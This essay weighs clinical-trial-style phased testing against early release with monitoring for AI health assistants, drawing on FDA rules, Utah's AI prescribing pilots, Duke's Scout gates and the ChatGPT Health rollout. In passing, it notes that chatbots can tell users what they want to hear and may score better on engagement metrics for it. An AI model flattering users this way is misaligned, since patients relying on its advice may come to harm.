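# Clinical trial phases as a model for releasing AI health assistants

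## How drugs and devices are tested in stages

Clinical trial phases are the stages in which researchers test a new drug on people. A few dozen volunteers take it first, then a few hundred patients, then up to a few thousand. The period before general sale is called premarket. In the postmarket period, once the drug is on sale, its maker and the authorities keep collecting reports of harm. Nobody knows beforehand exactly what a new drug will do to people, so the number of people exposed should grow only as fast as the knowledge about it.

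The same worry now applies to health assistants. These are chatbots that answer health questions from the public, with or without access to their medical records. They are built on large language models (software that has learned to write replies by processing huge amounts of text). A company can release one to millions of people in a day. Drug testing is the best-known method of gradually releasing a risky product to the public, so it is the obvious model to consider.

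### The four drug phases

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with animal data, manufacturing details and its study plans. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, reviewers then have 30 days to let the trials begin or impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops them. Holds are rare, and the grounds for one include unreasonable risk, unqualified investigators and misleading material for volunteers.

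The typical figures after that are as follows.

| Phase | People | Length | What researchers want to know | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the acute side effects? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does the drug seem to work, and with what side effects? | About 33% |
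| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it really benefit these patients? | 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | Varies | What else does it do once it is on sale? | Already approved |

Multiplying the pass rates for the three phases shows that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get past phase 3. Companies drop some of the others for lack of money or a market, but many turn out not to work or to do too much harm.

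Phase 1 uses dose escalation. Researchers use the animal data to choose a low starting dose and give it to a cohort (the group of people exposed at one stage) of perhaps eight volunteers. If nothing bad happens, the next cohort takes a higher dose. Each volunteer takes the drug once in a single ascending dose trial and repeatedly in a multiple ascending dose trial. The phase labels are less consistent than the table suggests. FDA puts the search for a tolerable dose in phase 1, while *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), puts both kinds of trial under phase 2b.

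Researchers test cancer drugs in patients from the start, often using a rule that oncologists call 3+3. Three patients take a dose. If none has a severe reaction, three new patients take the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves to the next dose only if none of them has a severe reaction. Two or more severe reactions at any dose end the escalation, and researchers treat the dose below as the most that patients can tolerate. This rule is an example of a phase gate, a decision point at which a product moves to more people only if results so far meet criteria fixed in advance.

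The timing of doses within a cohort also matters. In London in 2006, doctors gave the antibody TGN1412 to six healthy men about ten minutes apart, and all six were in intensive care within a day. Researchers now usually treat one or two volunteers first and wait before they treat the rest.

To pass phase 2, a drug has to show enough promise, at a dose patients can tolerate, to justify a large trial. It does not have to establish a benefit, which the FDA points out would take more than the few hundred patients enrolled. Two in three drugs do not get past this phase.

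Phase 3 depends on a randomised comparison. Researchers randomly assign patients either to the new drug or to a control group, which gets a placebo or the standard treatment. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything but the treatment, apart from chance differences whose likely size statisticians can calculate. Without a control group, researchers could not tell whether heart attacks among patients taking the drug were caused by it or would have happened anyway.

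Before filing for approval, a developer needs adequate data from two large controlled trials, though the law also lets FDA accept one trial with confirming evidence. The second trial guards against chance results. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about one chance in 40 of looking better than the control in a single trial, but only about one in 1,600 of doing so in two independent trials. FDA then has to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks found in the trials.

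Phase 4 studies take place after a drug is approved. Texas Woman's University's *Clinical Trials Phases* explains that they are done to learn more about the drug's safety and best use, and that the FDA requires some of them while the company agrees to others.

FDA controls the moves between phases less tightly than the diagram of a drug's progress implies. It has a formal say when it lets trials begin and when it decides on approval. In between, developers must tell the agency about new study plans and serious side effects, and it can still impose a hold. But the developer decides whether to go from phase 2 to phase 3, and it need not take FDA's advice on how to do so. Binding criteria at every step for a chatbot would be stricter than the rules drug companies face.

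### Safety boards and stopping rules

A data and safety monitoring board watches the results while a large trial is running. It consists of a handful of outside doctors and at least one statistician, none with a stake in the product. The people running the trial should not do this job, because they are not supposed to know which patients got the drug and often have reasons to want it to work. At set intervals, the board privately reviews each group's results and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The FDA requires such a board only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent, but sponsors commonly appoint one for any large trial in which patients may die or fall seriously ill.

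The board combines its own judgment with stopping rules in the trial's plan, which set out beforehand how strong the evidence must be at each review of the data to end the trial early. A trial may end early because of harm, clear benefit, or futility, which means it no longer has a realistic chance of showing a benefit.

Trials need stopping rules because repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false finding. If a useless drug is tested at the usual 5% level, that chance is 5% with one test but about 14% with five tests as the data build up. Many boards therefore use the O'Brien–Fleming rule, under which a trial stops early only if the evidence is very strong. With five looks, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing) has to be below about 0.000005 at the first look and about 0.04 at the last.

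Boards usually accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because people don't need proof beyond doubt that a drug is hurting patients before they stop giving it. In 2002 the board of the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 women after menopause, recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years because breast cancers had crossed the boundary set for that harm. Hormone therapy had been widely used for decades by then.

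### The device route

Medical devices go through fewer stages of testing than drugs. Antidote, a company that matches patients with trials, describes three in its guide *Clinical trial phases*. A feasibility study of 10 to 30 patients first checks safety and performance, a pivotal study of 150 to 300 then tests safety and effectiveness, and post-approval studies gather long-term information. Device trials don't include healthy volunteers, because devices go only to people who have the condition.

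Many devices, including software, reach the market without any such trial. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and mostly reserves full approval, with trial evidence, for the highest. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually files a premarket notification, or 510(k), arguing that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. To qualify, the product must have the same intended use and either the same technology or differences that raise no new safety questions. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this, and for software that can mean running it on stored cases. Makers of most low-risk devices don't have to file a 510(k).

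FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, most of them by comparison with an existing product. None of them uses generative AI, which produces text or images, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The first company to seek clearance for a generative device will therefore have no generative product to compare it with. FDA is also running a pilot, TEMPO, that reverses the usual order by letting companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

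The stricter route doesn't catch everything either. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research in the medical journal JAMA, which found that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a ten-year period later had serious recalls. A recall can mean a repair or a new warning label, so this is not a count of injured patients. The recalled devices had no consistent features that might have identified them in advance, which is a reason to keep monitoring devices after approval.

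### Reports after release

Postmarket surveillance is the collection and analysis of safety data once a product is in general use. Much of it relies on reports of adverse events, which are harms that follow use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. A spontaneous report is one that a patient, clinician or company submits outside of a study.

Drug companies are legally required to report serious and unexpected adverse events to FDA within 15 days, and the rest in periodic summaries. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS).

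For devices, the duty to report extends beyond manufacturers and importers to hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. These reports go into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. The public can search both the drug and device databases, but they contain only the problems that someone reported. They also lack the total number of people or uses, which is needed to calculate how often harm occurs.

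### Where US law puts a health assistant

In July 2026 OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Health to adults in the United States (Campbell, *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*, 2026). It includes a dedicated space for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026). Whether such a product is a medical device depends on its intended use. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and FDA infers that intention largely from the maker's claims and the product's design. In 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not process medical images or signals from the body; it must work from medical information, such as records and guidelines; it must give its recommendations to a health professional; and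 that professional must be able to check the basis for them instead of relying mainly on the software. A health assistant for the public does not qualify for the exclusion, because its recommendations do not go to a health professional. Under FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on 29 January 2026, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of the agency's examples is an app that works out a diabetic patient's insulin dose.

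FDA does not enforce the device rules against every product that might be a device. Under its *General Wellness* (2026) guidance of 6 January, it leaves alone low-risk products for things like fitness, sleep, stress and weight. It will not examine whether they are devices, and if they are, it will not enforce premarket review or adverse event reporting. Makers can mention diseases only in limited ways. They may promote healthy habits that "may help living well with type 2 diabetes", but may not claim to treat an anxiety disorder. The January revision mainly clarified the policy on wearables and user notifications, and FDA staff told a town hall that the policy's basic tenets had not changed. A chatbot that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is hard to fit into this category. Yet commercial chatbots do not currently fall under FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive,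 and the agency has drawn no clear line between giving health information and giving a recommendation. Its August 2026 discussion paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that in November the agency was still planning its policy. A senator has also drafted a bill to give FDA new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

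For now, a company can release a general-purpose chatbot that answers health questions without asking the FDA first, without a trial or a safety board, and without a duty to report harms to the agency afterwards. Releasing it in stages is voluntary, and the company chooses the stages. It could borrow features of drug trials, such as small first cohorts, a control group, and outsiders who see the results and can call for a halt. But those features were designed for a substance that stays the same from one patient to the next, so they may not all carry over to a chatbot.

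## The case for phased testing before wide release

Testing a health assistant in phases is mainly useful for catching common harms before wide release. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice to one user in 100. Among 300 supervised users, about three would get such advice, and clinicians reading every conversation would have a good chance of noticing it. If the company instead released the product to a million people at once, about 10,000 would get dangerous advice. The company could have found this risk beforehand, and most of the users would not know they were among the first to try the product. A trial of 300 people is far too small to reveal a harm that affects one person in 10,000, but it is still worth running to catch more common harms.

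The first steps are also easier for software than for drugs. Developers can first test a health assistant on stored questions, where a wrong answer hurts nobody, while even the first phase of a drug trial requires giving people the drug.

### Two sets of phases

Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) made an early proposal in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, which maps the testing of medical AI onto the drug trial phases and adds a phase 0 for the work that comes before them.

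| Phase | What researchers do | With whom | What would stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Find out what users need, check the data for errors, gaps and bias, and measure accuracy on a limited set of cases | Stored data, and clinicians whose work they observe | Bad data, or too many errors given the damage an error would do |
| 1 | Set the balance between missed cases and false alarms, and have people use the tool in made-up scenarios | A small number of intended users or experts | Users misread the output, trust it too much or cannot catch its mistakes |
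| 2 | Compare versions in controlled tests and run a pilot in a clinic | Representative users in a medical setting | No improvement in intermediate measures, such as how often decisions follow treatment guidelines |
| 3 | Run a large trial, ideally randomised, against standard care | Clinicians and patients, often at several sites | No benefit to health, or new harms |
| 4 | Watch for falling performance and unexpected harms | Everyone who uses the tool | Performance drops, or the tool reaches patients it was not meant for |

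Park and colleagues describe what each phase should establish, and the last column is based on their description. They don't specify cohort sizes or pass marks. All six authors worked for IBM, which was selling medical AI at the time. They recommend that developers ideally not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases.

One useful proposal for phase 3 testing of health assistants is to compare people who make decisions with the tool against people who make them without it. A test that only compared the tool's answers with a doctor's would miss what users do with the answers.

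Jacqueline You and four colleagues published a four-phase version of this approach in *npj Digital Medicine* in February 2025. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) summarizes the first phase as a test of safety. A hospital team runs the model on old records or in a shadow deployment, where it works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. Only the team sees the results. The team checks whether the model's training data resemble the hospital's own patients and whether the model does worse for some groups. Poor results on either check would be a reason to stop.

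The second phase, efficacy, moves to live data. The model usually still runs in the background, and few if any clinical staff see its output. In one example, software predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit, but the staff treating them could not see the predictions. During this phase, the team sets thresholds for later monitoring and decides which nurse, doctor or pharmacist will act on the output. The model stays in the background until the team has thoroughly checked its performance.

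In the third phase, effectiveness, several clinics use the tool and the team compares it with the existing standard of care. Stanford and Mass General Brigham did this with software that drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients, comparing the drafts with notes clinicians had written themselves. There is little reason to move a tool into wider use if it does no better than current practice. The last phase is monitoring, which includes withdrawing tools that turn out not to work.

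The scheme proposed by You et al. is more cautious than the one proposed by Park et al. In the You et al. scheme, the model has little or no influence on a patient's care until phase 3, while Park et al. allow a pilot in a clinic in phase 2.

### Users without a clinician

Both proposals are for health systems, where a clinician usually stands between the software and the patient. People often use a health assistant alone at home, where several of the safeguards no longer work.

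A hospital can test a model in shadow deployment, hiding its predictions from staff, because they will treat the patient anyway. The user of a health assistant is waiting for a reply, and what they write next depends on it, so hiding the reply ends the conversation. The closest substitute is to have clinicians answer the questions while the assistant drafts hidden replies. That tests the drafts, but it doesn't show how people would react to them.

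The team also loses its feedback. Park and colleagues expect outcome data to build up automatically in health records, and You and colleagues want hospitals to study the comments that clinicians leave when they override an alert. A company with a public chatbot usually won't find out whether a user went to hospital unless the user comes back and reports it. It also can't count on users to override bad advice, since many asked because they didn't know the answer.

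The comparison in phase 3 is harder to define when people use the assistant at home. In a hospital, the standard of care is whatever the staff do now, but at home it might be a search engine, a call to a nurse, a relative's opinion or nothing at all.

A company could still release an assistant in phases, but it would have to build the supervision that a hospital already has. Clinicians would need to read the conversations, and someone would need to contact users afterwards.

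### Utah's prescribing pilots

Two pilots in Utah deal with the problem by bringing a physician back into the process, at least at first. The state can suspend particular rules for a company for 12 months while it collects data on an AI product.

The first pilot, with the company Doctronic, began around the start of 2026. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Patients prove who they are, photograph the pill bottle and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in their health. The AI cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

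The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review for prescription renewals. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after it is made. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

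The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, gives the first threshold as 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be much stricter than the 250 patients in the signed text. The approved list has more than 170 drugs, including the blood thinner apixaban. If each of the 250 patients renewed one drug, each drug would average fewer than two patients. The AI could therefore start renewing some drugs without prior approval even though no physician had ever checked how it handled them.

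Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". That was premature, because physicians were still approving every renewal. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to rate the cases in which the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The update does not give the number of patients or renewals, so a reader cannot tell how reassuring the lack of serious incidents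 is.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because the pilot was still in its first phase and a physician was reviewing every refill. Officials added that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before the second phase could begin. One practical merit of phases is that the state could continue the pilot while critics objected, because the AI was not yet acting alone.

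Utah approved a pilot with another company, Nolla Health, in October 2026. Its AI writes new prescriptions for acne, a step beyond renewing what a doctor has already chosen, but it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm resulting from the AI's output.

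Doctronic also runs a free assistant that answers any health question. In its proposal to the state, the company said people had already used the assistant for more than 14 million chats. Utah closely supervises Doctronic's prescription renewals, but the agreement and its phases do not cover the assistant, even though it has a broader scope. Doctronic needed the state's permission for renewals because prescribing requires a licence, but it could offer the assistant to everyone without first getting approval.

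### Duke's gates for record searches

Duke University's health system uses scored checkpoints for Scout, a tool for clinicians built on a large language model. Scout searches one patient's records and answers a clinician's question with a citation for each claim. Clinicians can save an instruction, such as one for drafting a discharge summary, and share it with colleagues.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a saved task reaches more users. One clinician can use it without further evidence but must check every output. At the trial stage, with up to about five users, a local team must show more than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patient cases. At the next stage, with about 6 to 20 users, the team evaluates at least 30 runs, adds safety to the criteria,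 prepares teaching material and sends the results to the institute that runs Scout. After formal approval, all eligible users can use the task, and automated checks continue.

By early August 2026, clinicians had saved 752 tasks, two of which had full approval. Many clinicians may have wanted a task only for their own use, so the other 750 were not necessarily rejected.

Scout as a whole also reached its users gradually. Duke first ran a randomised trial in which clinicians worked both with and without it. With Scout, they finished tasks in 37.6% less time, and their work met a preset standard for being no less accurate. Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found nothing made up. Duke then widened access through groups of clinicians who had agreed to take part in research, and 867 people had used Scout before Duke opened it to 8,306 accounts on 9 July 2026.

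Staff found two defects between the trial and the full launch. In April, clinicians testing a discharge summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors record medication could spot the mistake. No affected summary had reached a patient's chart. Duke banned dose calculations, first in that task and eventually for all users. In May, testers found a rare failure that could have let Scout answer with no supporting evidence.

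A supervised group caught a dangerous error before thousands of people had access, which is good evidence for phased testing. The error is also a warning about health assistants, because a patient at home who received the wrong total dose would probably have had no way of knowing.

### How good the thresholds are

In Utah, the companies wrote the safety plans and the state approved them. State officials say several medical professionals reviewed Doctronic's plan before launch and suggested many changes, a lot of which went into the pilot. But the plan gives no reason for choosing 250 patients.

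As evidence, Doctronic offered a study, co-authored by its chief executive, of 500 online urgent-care visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its first diagnosis matched in 81%. These results are some evidence of how the AI handles new complaints, but much weaker evidence of whether it can tell when a patient should stop taking a drug they have used for years. Nolla's evidence is similarly indirect. The registry site ClinicalTrialsFinder, under *Evaluation of One-Shot Vision Differential Diagnosis*, lists a Nolla study of AI medical interviewing as recruiting 30 participants, all licensed clinicians.

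The 100, 250 and 500 case counts determine how long close supervision lasts, but not what the results must be when it ends. Doctronic's plan names measures for its first phase: how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Only the agreement rate has much to do with safety, and the plan sets no passing rate. Physicians who get used to approving the AI's decisions may also agree too readily, which is the excessive trust that Park and colleagues want researchers to test for. The company must report any adverse health outcome it learns of, and the state can end the pilot at any time, but no set number of adverse outcomes would stop it automatically.

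The 3+3 rule for cancer drugs uses even smaller groups, but it sets in advance how many severe reactions will stop dose escalation. Utah's officials will have to decide what "consistent safety" means after seeing the results, which leaves more room for pressure from the company or its critics.

Duke's 85% threshold is a weak pass mark. If reviewers pass or fail each case, a task has to succeed on all five to score above 85%, and a task that fails one time in ten would still pass 59% of the time. The Duke institute that built Scout also reviews the results, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had independently validated the thresholds. The thresholds suit a setting where clinicians check the output, but they would be too loose for a product whose users can't check it.

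*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review of trial designs, also found that existing frameworks do not specify when a worrying monitoring result should trigger a formal re-evaluation. A review of surgical AI, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, sensibly suggests that the evidence should be stronger the closer the AI's output comes to an irreversible action. A health assistant that explains a cholesterol result could then pass with less evidence than one that tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital.

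Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects that companies are choosing their own benchmarks, persuading regulators to accept them, and studying performance only after they deploy. The alternative would be something like a medical licence, with national standards of competence that an AI must meet before it treats anyone and continued oversight afterwards. Exam questions would not be enough, because a model can do well on them and still invent facts or tell users what they want to hear. Such a licence could work alongside phased testing, and its main contribution would be an outside body to set the pass marks.

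### Time and money

One objection to phased testing is that trials are slow and expensive. Park et al. accept that large clinical studies need a lot of resources, often including several sites and dedicated staff. You et al. expect most of the work to happen at big academic hospitals, and they count staff training and maintenance as costs alongside the software. A company may also have replaced its model by the time results from a long trial come out.

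Delay can hurt patients too. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. It cites estimates that Americans' failure to take medication as prescribed adds $100 billion to $300 billion a year to health costs. If an AI makes prescription renewals easier, some people will go without their pills while the state waits for more data.

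People who favour phases can answer that how much harm a delay does depends on whether the product works, which the trials are meant to find out. Three months into its pilot, Utah still lacked robust evidence that AI prescription renewals helped anyone. Like these AI products, most drugs look promising when they enter human trials, and most of them fail.

They can also point out that software trials don't have to take as long as drug trials. Duke finished its randomised trial in about four months and opened Scout to the whole health system about ten months after the trial began, with a security review in between. But Duke measured how quickly clinicians finished a task and how good the result was, and it could measure both almost immediately. A trial of whether a health assistant gets people to hospital in time would need many more users, and researchers would have to find out what happened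 to them.

The early phases cost much less than a large randomised trial. If 300 users each had ten conversations and a clinician spent ten minutes reading each one, the review would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. That is a small expense for a company about to offer the product to millions, and skipping it is hard to justify. The case for making everyone wait for a large randomised trial is weaker, because the trial would account for most of the cost and delay.

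## The case for early release with monitoring

The argument for releasing health assistants early begins with the fact that people already use chatbots for health advice. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July the number had passed 300 million. Delaying a drug protects the public from its side effects because the drug is not on sale during trials, but delaying a health assistant mostly means that people put the same questions to an ordinary chatbot, which knows less about them.

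Many people ask chatbots about their health when there is nobody else to ask. Microsoft's analysis of more than 500,000 conversations with its chatbot Copilot from January 2026 found that personal health questions rose sharply in the evening and overnight, and that one in seven was about someone else, such as a child or a parent (Fortune, 2026). Even some critics of ChatGPT Health accept that access matters. Anil Dash, who campaigns for more humane technology, thought that giving medical information to a chatbot "isn't a good idea" but also called it "far more accessible than 99% of people's healthcare that they can afford", according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*.

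Delay could also do more harm than it prevents. Suppose a health assistant gets one user in 20,000 to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home too long, and wrongly reassures one in 100,000 who would otherwise have gone. In a year with 100 million users, it would help 5,000 people and harm 1,000. Delaying its release by a year would spare the 1,000 but leave the 5,000 without that help. Someone who gets bad advice can complain or sue, but people harmed by a delay are harder to identify because they never find out that the assistant would have helped them.

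Those rates are invented, though, and nobody knows the real ones. If they were the other way round, the same reasoning would favour waiting.

Another weakness of the argument from existing use is that OpenAI created much of that use by releasing a general chatbot. If existing use were enough to justify a health feature, a company could avoid testing by releasing a general product first and pointing to the health questions people asked it. People who treated the chatbot's answers as rough guesses may also start treating them as advice about their own case once it can read their medical records.

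A Florida lawsuit shows how hard it is to separate the new feature from the old product. The plaintiff claims that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. He wants the court to stop ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. But ChatGPT Health did not exist in 2025, and stopping it would leave the chatbot that he says endangered him available.

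### Learning from real users

Supporters of early release also argue that some problems appear only in real use. Google's experience with Fitbit Insights explorer is an example. This chatbot answered questions about the sleep, activity and heart data from a user's Fitbit and was not meant to give medical advice. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tested and released it.

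Before release, the team compiled 385 realistic questions and another 19,490, some of them innocent-looking, designed to draw out unsafe answers. Fifteen physicians and scientists judged how likely the chatbot's answers were to hurt someone who followed them. Google then made the chatbot available to American adults with a paid Fitbit subscription and an Android phone who opted in. Over five months, 13,300 people used it.

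Surveys, diaries and interviews revealed problems that the earlier tests had missed. The chatbot could not discuss many kinds of Fitbit data. It often told people things they already knew, and many users did not know what to ask. They also disliked that it did not remember earlier conversations, so Google gave the next version a memory.

All of these complaints are about usefulness. Winslow and colleagues do not report how many of the 13,300 users, if any, were harmed. Their feedback came from 383 survey responses, 20 diaries and 30 interviews, and a user can easily tell that a chatbot is repetitive but may not know that its advice is wrong. The Fitbit release is therefore good evidence that companies learn what users want by releasing a product, but much weaker evidence that they learn about injuries that way.

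### How software companies release in stages

Software companies usually test a new feature with developers, then other employees, then outside volunteers before releasing it to everyone. Google's Fitbit team kept three versions for this purpose: one that developers could change freely, a more stable one for measuring speed and accuracy, and one for the larger group of testers.

Volunteers often come from a waitlist, so the company can choose how many to admit each week. These volunteers expect some faults. They are also keener on the product than most people, and probably more comfortable with technology, so they may not run into the problems that a confused or very ill user would.

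After that, many companies use a percentage release. The software gives each account a number from 0 to 99 and turns the feature on for accounts below a threshold. The company might start at 1%, then go to 10%, 50% and 100%, pausing at each step to watch for crashes, slow replies and complaints. For a product with 300 million weekly users, 1% is three million people, a thousand times as many as in a large phase 3 drug trial.

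An A/B test is technically a randomised controlled trial, in which a company randomly gives some accounts one version of its software and some another, then compares what people do. It is far cheaper than a medical trial. However, companies usually measure clicks, ratings and whether people come back, because the software records those automatically. These measures don't show whether a user with chest pain got to hospital, and a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear might even score better on them.

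If something goes wrong, the company can return everyone to the earlier version, sometimes within minutes, whereas a drug company cannot remove pills from people's homes. This is probably the best reason to accept less evidence before releasing software than before releasing a drug. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and the company gets no automatic alert when a user stays at home with a blood clot, as it would if the software crashed.

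Phase gates are meant to keep an unsafe product from spreading. A software rollout also proceeds in steps, but usually to find faults, check that the servers can handle the load and see whether people like the feature. The company can move to the next step when nothing looks wrong, even if nobody has checked for injuries. It could add safety criteria to each step, and the software would make them easy to enforce.

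### The release of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group from a waitlist on 7 January 2026. People with free or paid personal accounts were eligible, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It planned to make the product available to all users on the web and iPhones "in the coming weeks". The wider release came 28 weeks later, on 23 July, and covered only adults in the United States. OpenAI's announcement of that release, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), gives no reason for the delay.

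The product released to the public differed somewhat from the one the early group had tried. In January, ChatGPT Health was a separate space, and nothing from a user's medical records could pass into other conversations. OpenAI then found that most health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, so it redesigned the feature. Since July, ChatGPT has been able to use connected records in any conversation, if the user allows it. The models had also changed. Free users got GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol by the July launch.

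OpenAI kept changing the feature after the launch. In July, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before using someone's records. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, connections made since September follow the user's general setting for plugins, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions." The page also explains how parents can turn the feature off for linked teen accounts, which implies that some teenagers now have it. A drug company would normally need further evidence before marketing an adult drug for teenagers.

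OpenAI disclosed a fair amount about how it tests its models. It works with more than 260 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and by June they had reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Their feedback helps shape the models and the tests.

One of those tests is HealthBench, which OpenAI created with the physicians. It consists of realistic health conversations, each with a rubric listing what physicians think a good reply should do. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might include telling the user to call an ambulance and asking when the pain began. Scoring a reply against the rubric shows more than an exam question would, because the model has to identify what matters in a messy situation. HealthBench Professional applies the approach to harder tasks, and every GPT-5.6 model did better on it than GPT-5.5.

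A higher overall score does not rule out rare, dangerous failures. A model could explain thousands of lab results more clearly and still give terrible advice about one unusual drug combination. OpenAI made the test, trained the models and reported the results, so an independent check of the results would help.

The most relevant testing was probably the last step. OpenAI says physicians "extensively tested" the feature before release, including with connected health data. But its announcement omits how many physicians took part, how many cases they tried and how often they found an unsafe answer. It also omits the size of the early group, the results OpenAI required before letting more people in, and whether any early users came to harm. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the 28 weeks produced good evidence of safety or mainly a better design.

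OpenAI disclosed more about a product for hospitals. Its *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports 4,363 ratings by physicians across 27 clinical uses, with 99.1% of responses rated safe. The public needs such figures more, because it has no clinician to check the answers.

OpenAI gave reporters one set of safety figures at the July launch. According to Fierce Healthcare, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, said its latest models recommended immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when it was needed and avoided recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. These results are impressive if the test cases resemble what users write. Mount Sinai researchers had earlier found that the January version under-triaged some cases, advising less urgent care than they required.

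Even 99% accuracy would leave many people with the wrong advice at this scale. Suppose that one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users has an emergency. If ChatGPT missed 1% of those emergencies, it would fail 3,000 people a week. If it wrongly sent 1% of the other users to hospital, that would add about three million visits a week, far more than emergency departments could comfortably absorb. The real numbers could be much lower, because not every user asks about symptoms.

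### The June results

A month before the wide release, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported two results that bear directly on the case for early release.

OpenAI compared ChatGPT with doctors by asking physicians to write replies to representative health conversations. They had unlimited time and could use the internet, but not AI. Other physicians then judged 3,500 replies, some from these physicians and the rest from several models, on accuracy, completeness, communication, whether they followed instructions, and how well they would help someone make a health decision. The judges rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and the older models on these criteria. It also less often missed a warning sign, failed to refer someone to care, or failed to ask for information it needed.

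The free version of ChatGPT apparently answers health questions better than doctors who have unlimited time to write a response. This strongly supports early release, because most people with a health question at midnight cannot get such an answer from a doctor. If the comparison is right, there should be a good reason for withholding ChatGPT from them.

However, the comparison covers only the quality of written replies. Doctors can usually also examine a patient, hear that someone is short of breath, order a blood test and call back the next day. The study also did not follow real patients to see what they did after reading a reply. The 3,500 replies, divided among the physicians and several models, are too few to provide much evidence about rare failures. If one reply in 5,000 were dangerous, the panel might never have seen one. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether the reviewers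 knew which replies came from AI. Knowing this could have affected their ratings in either direction.

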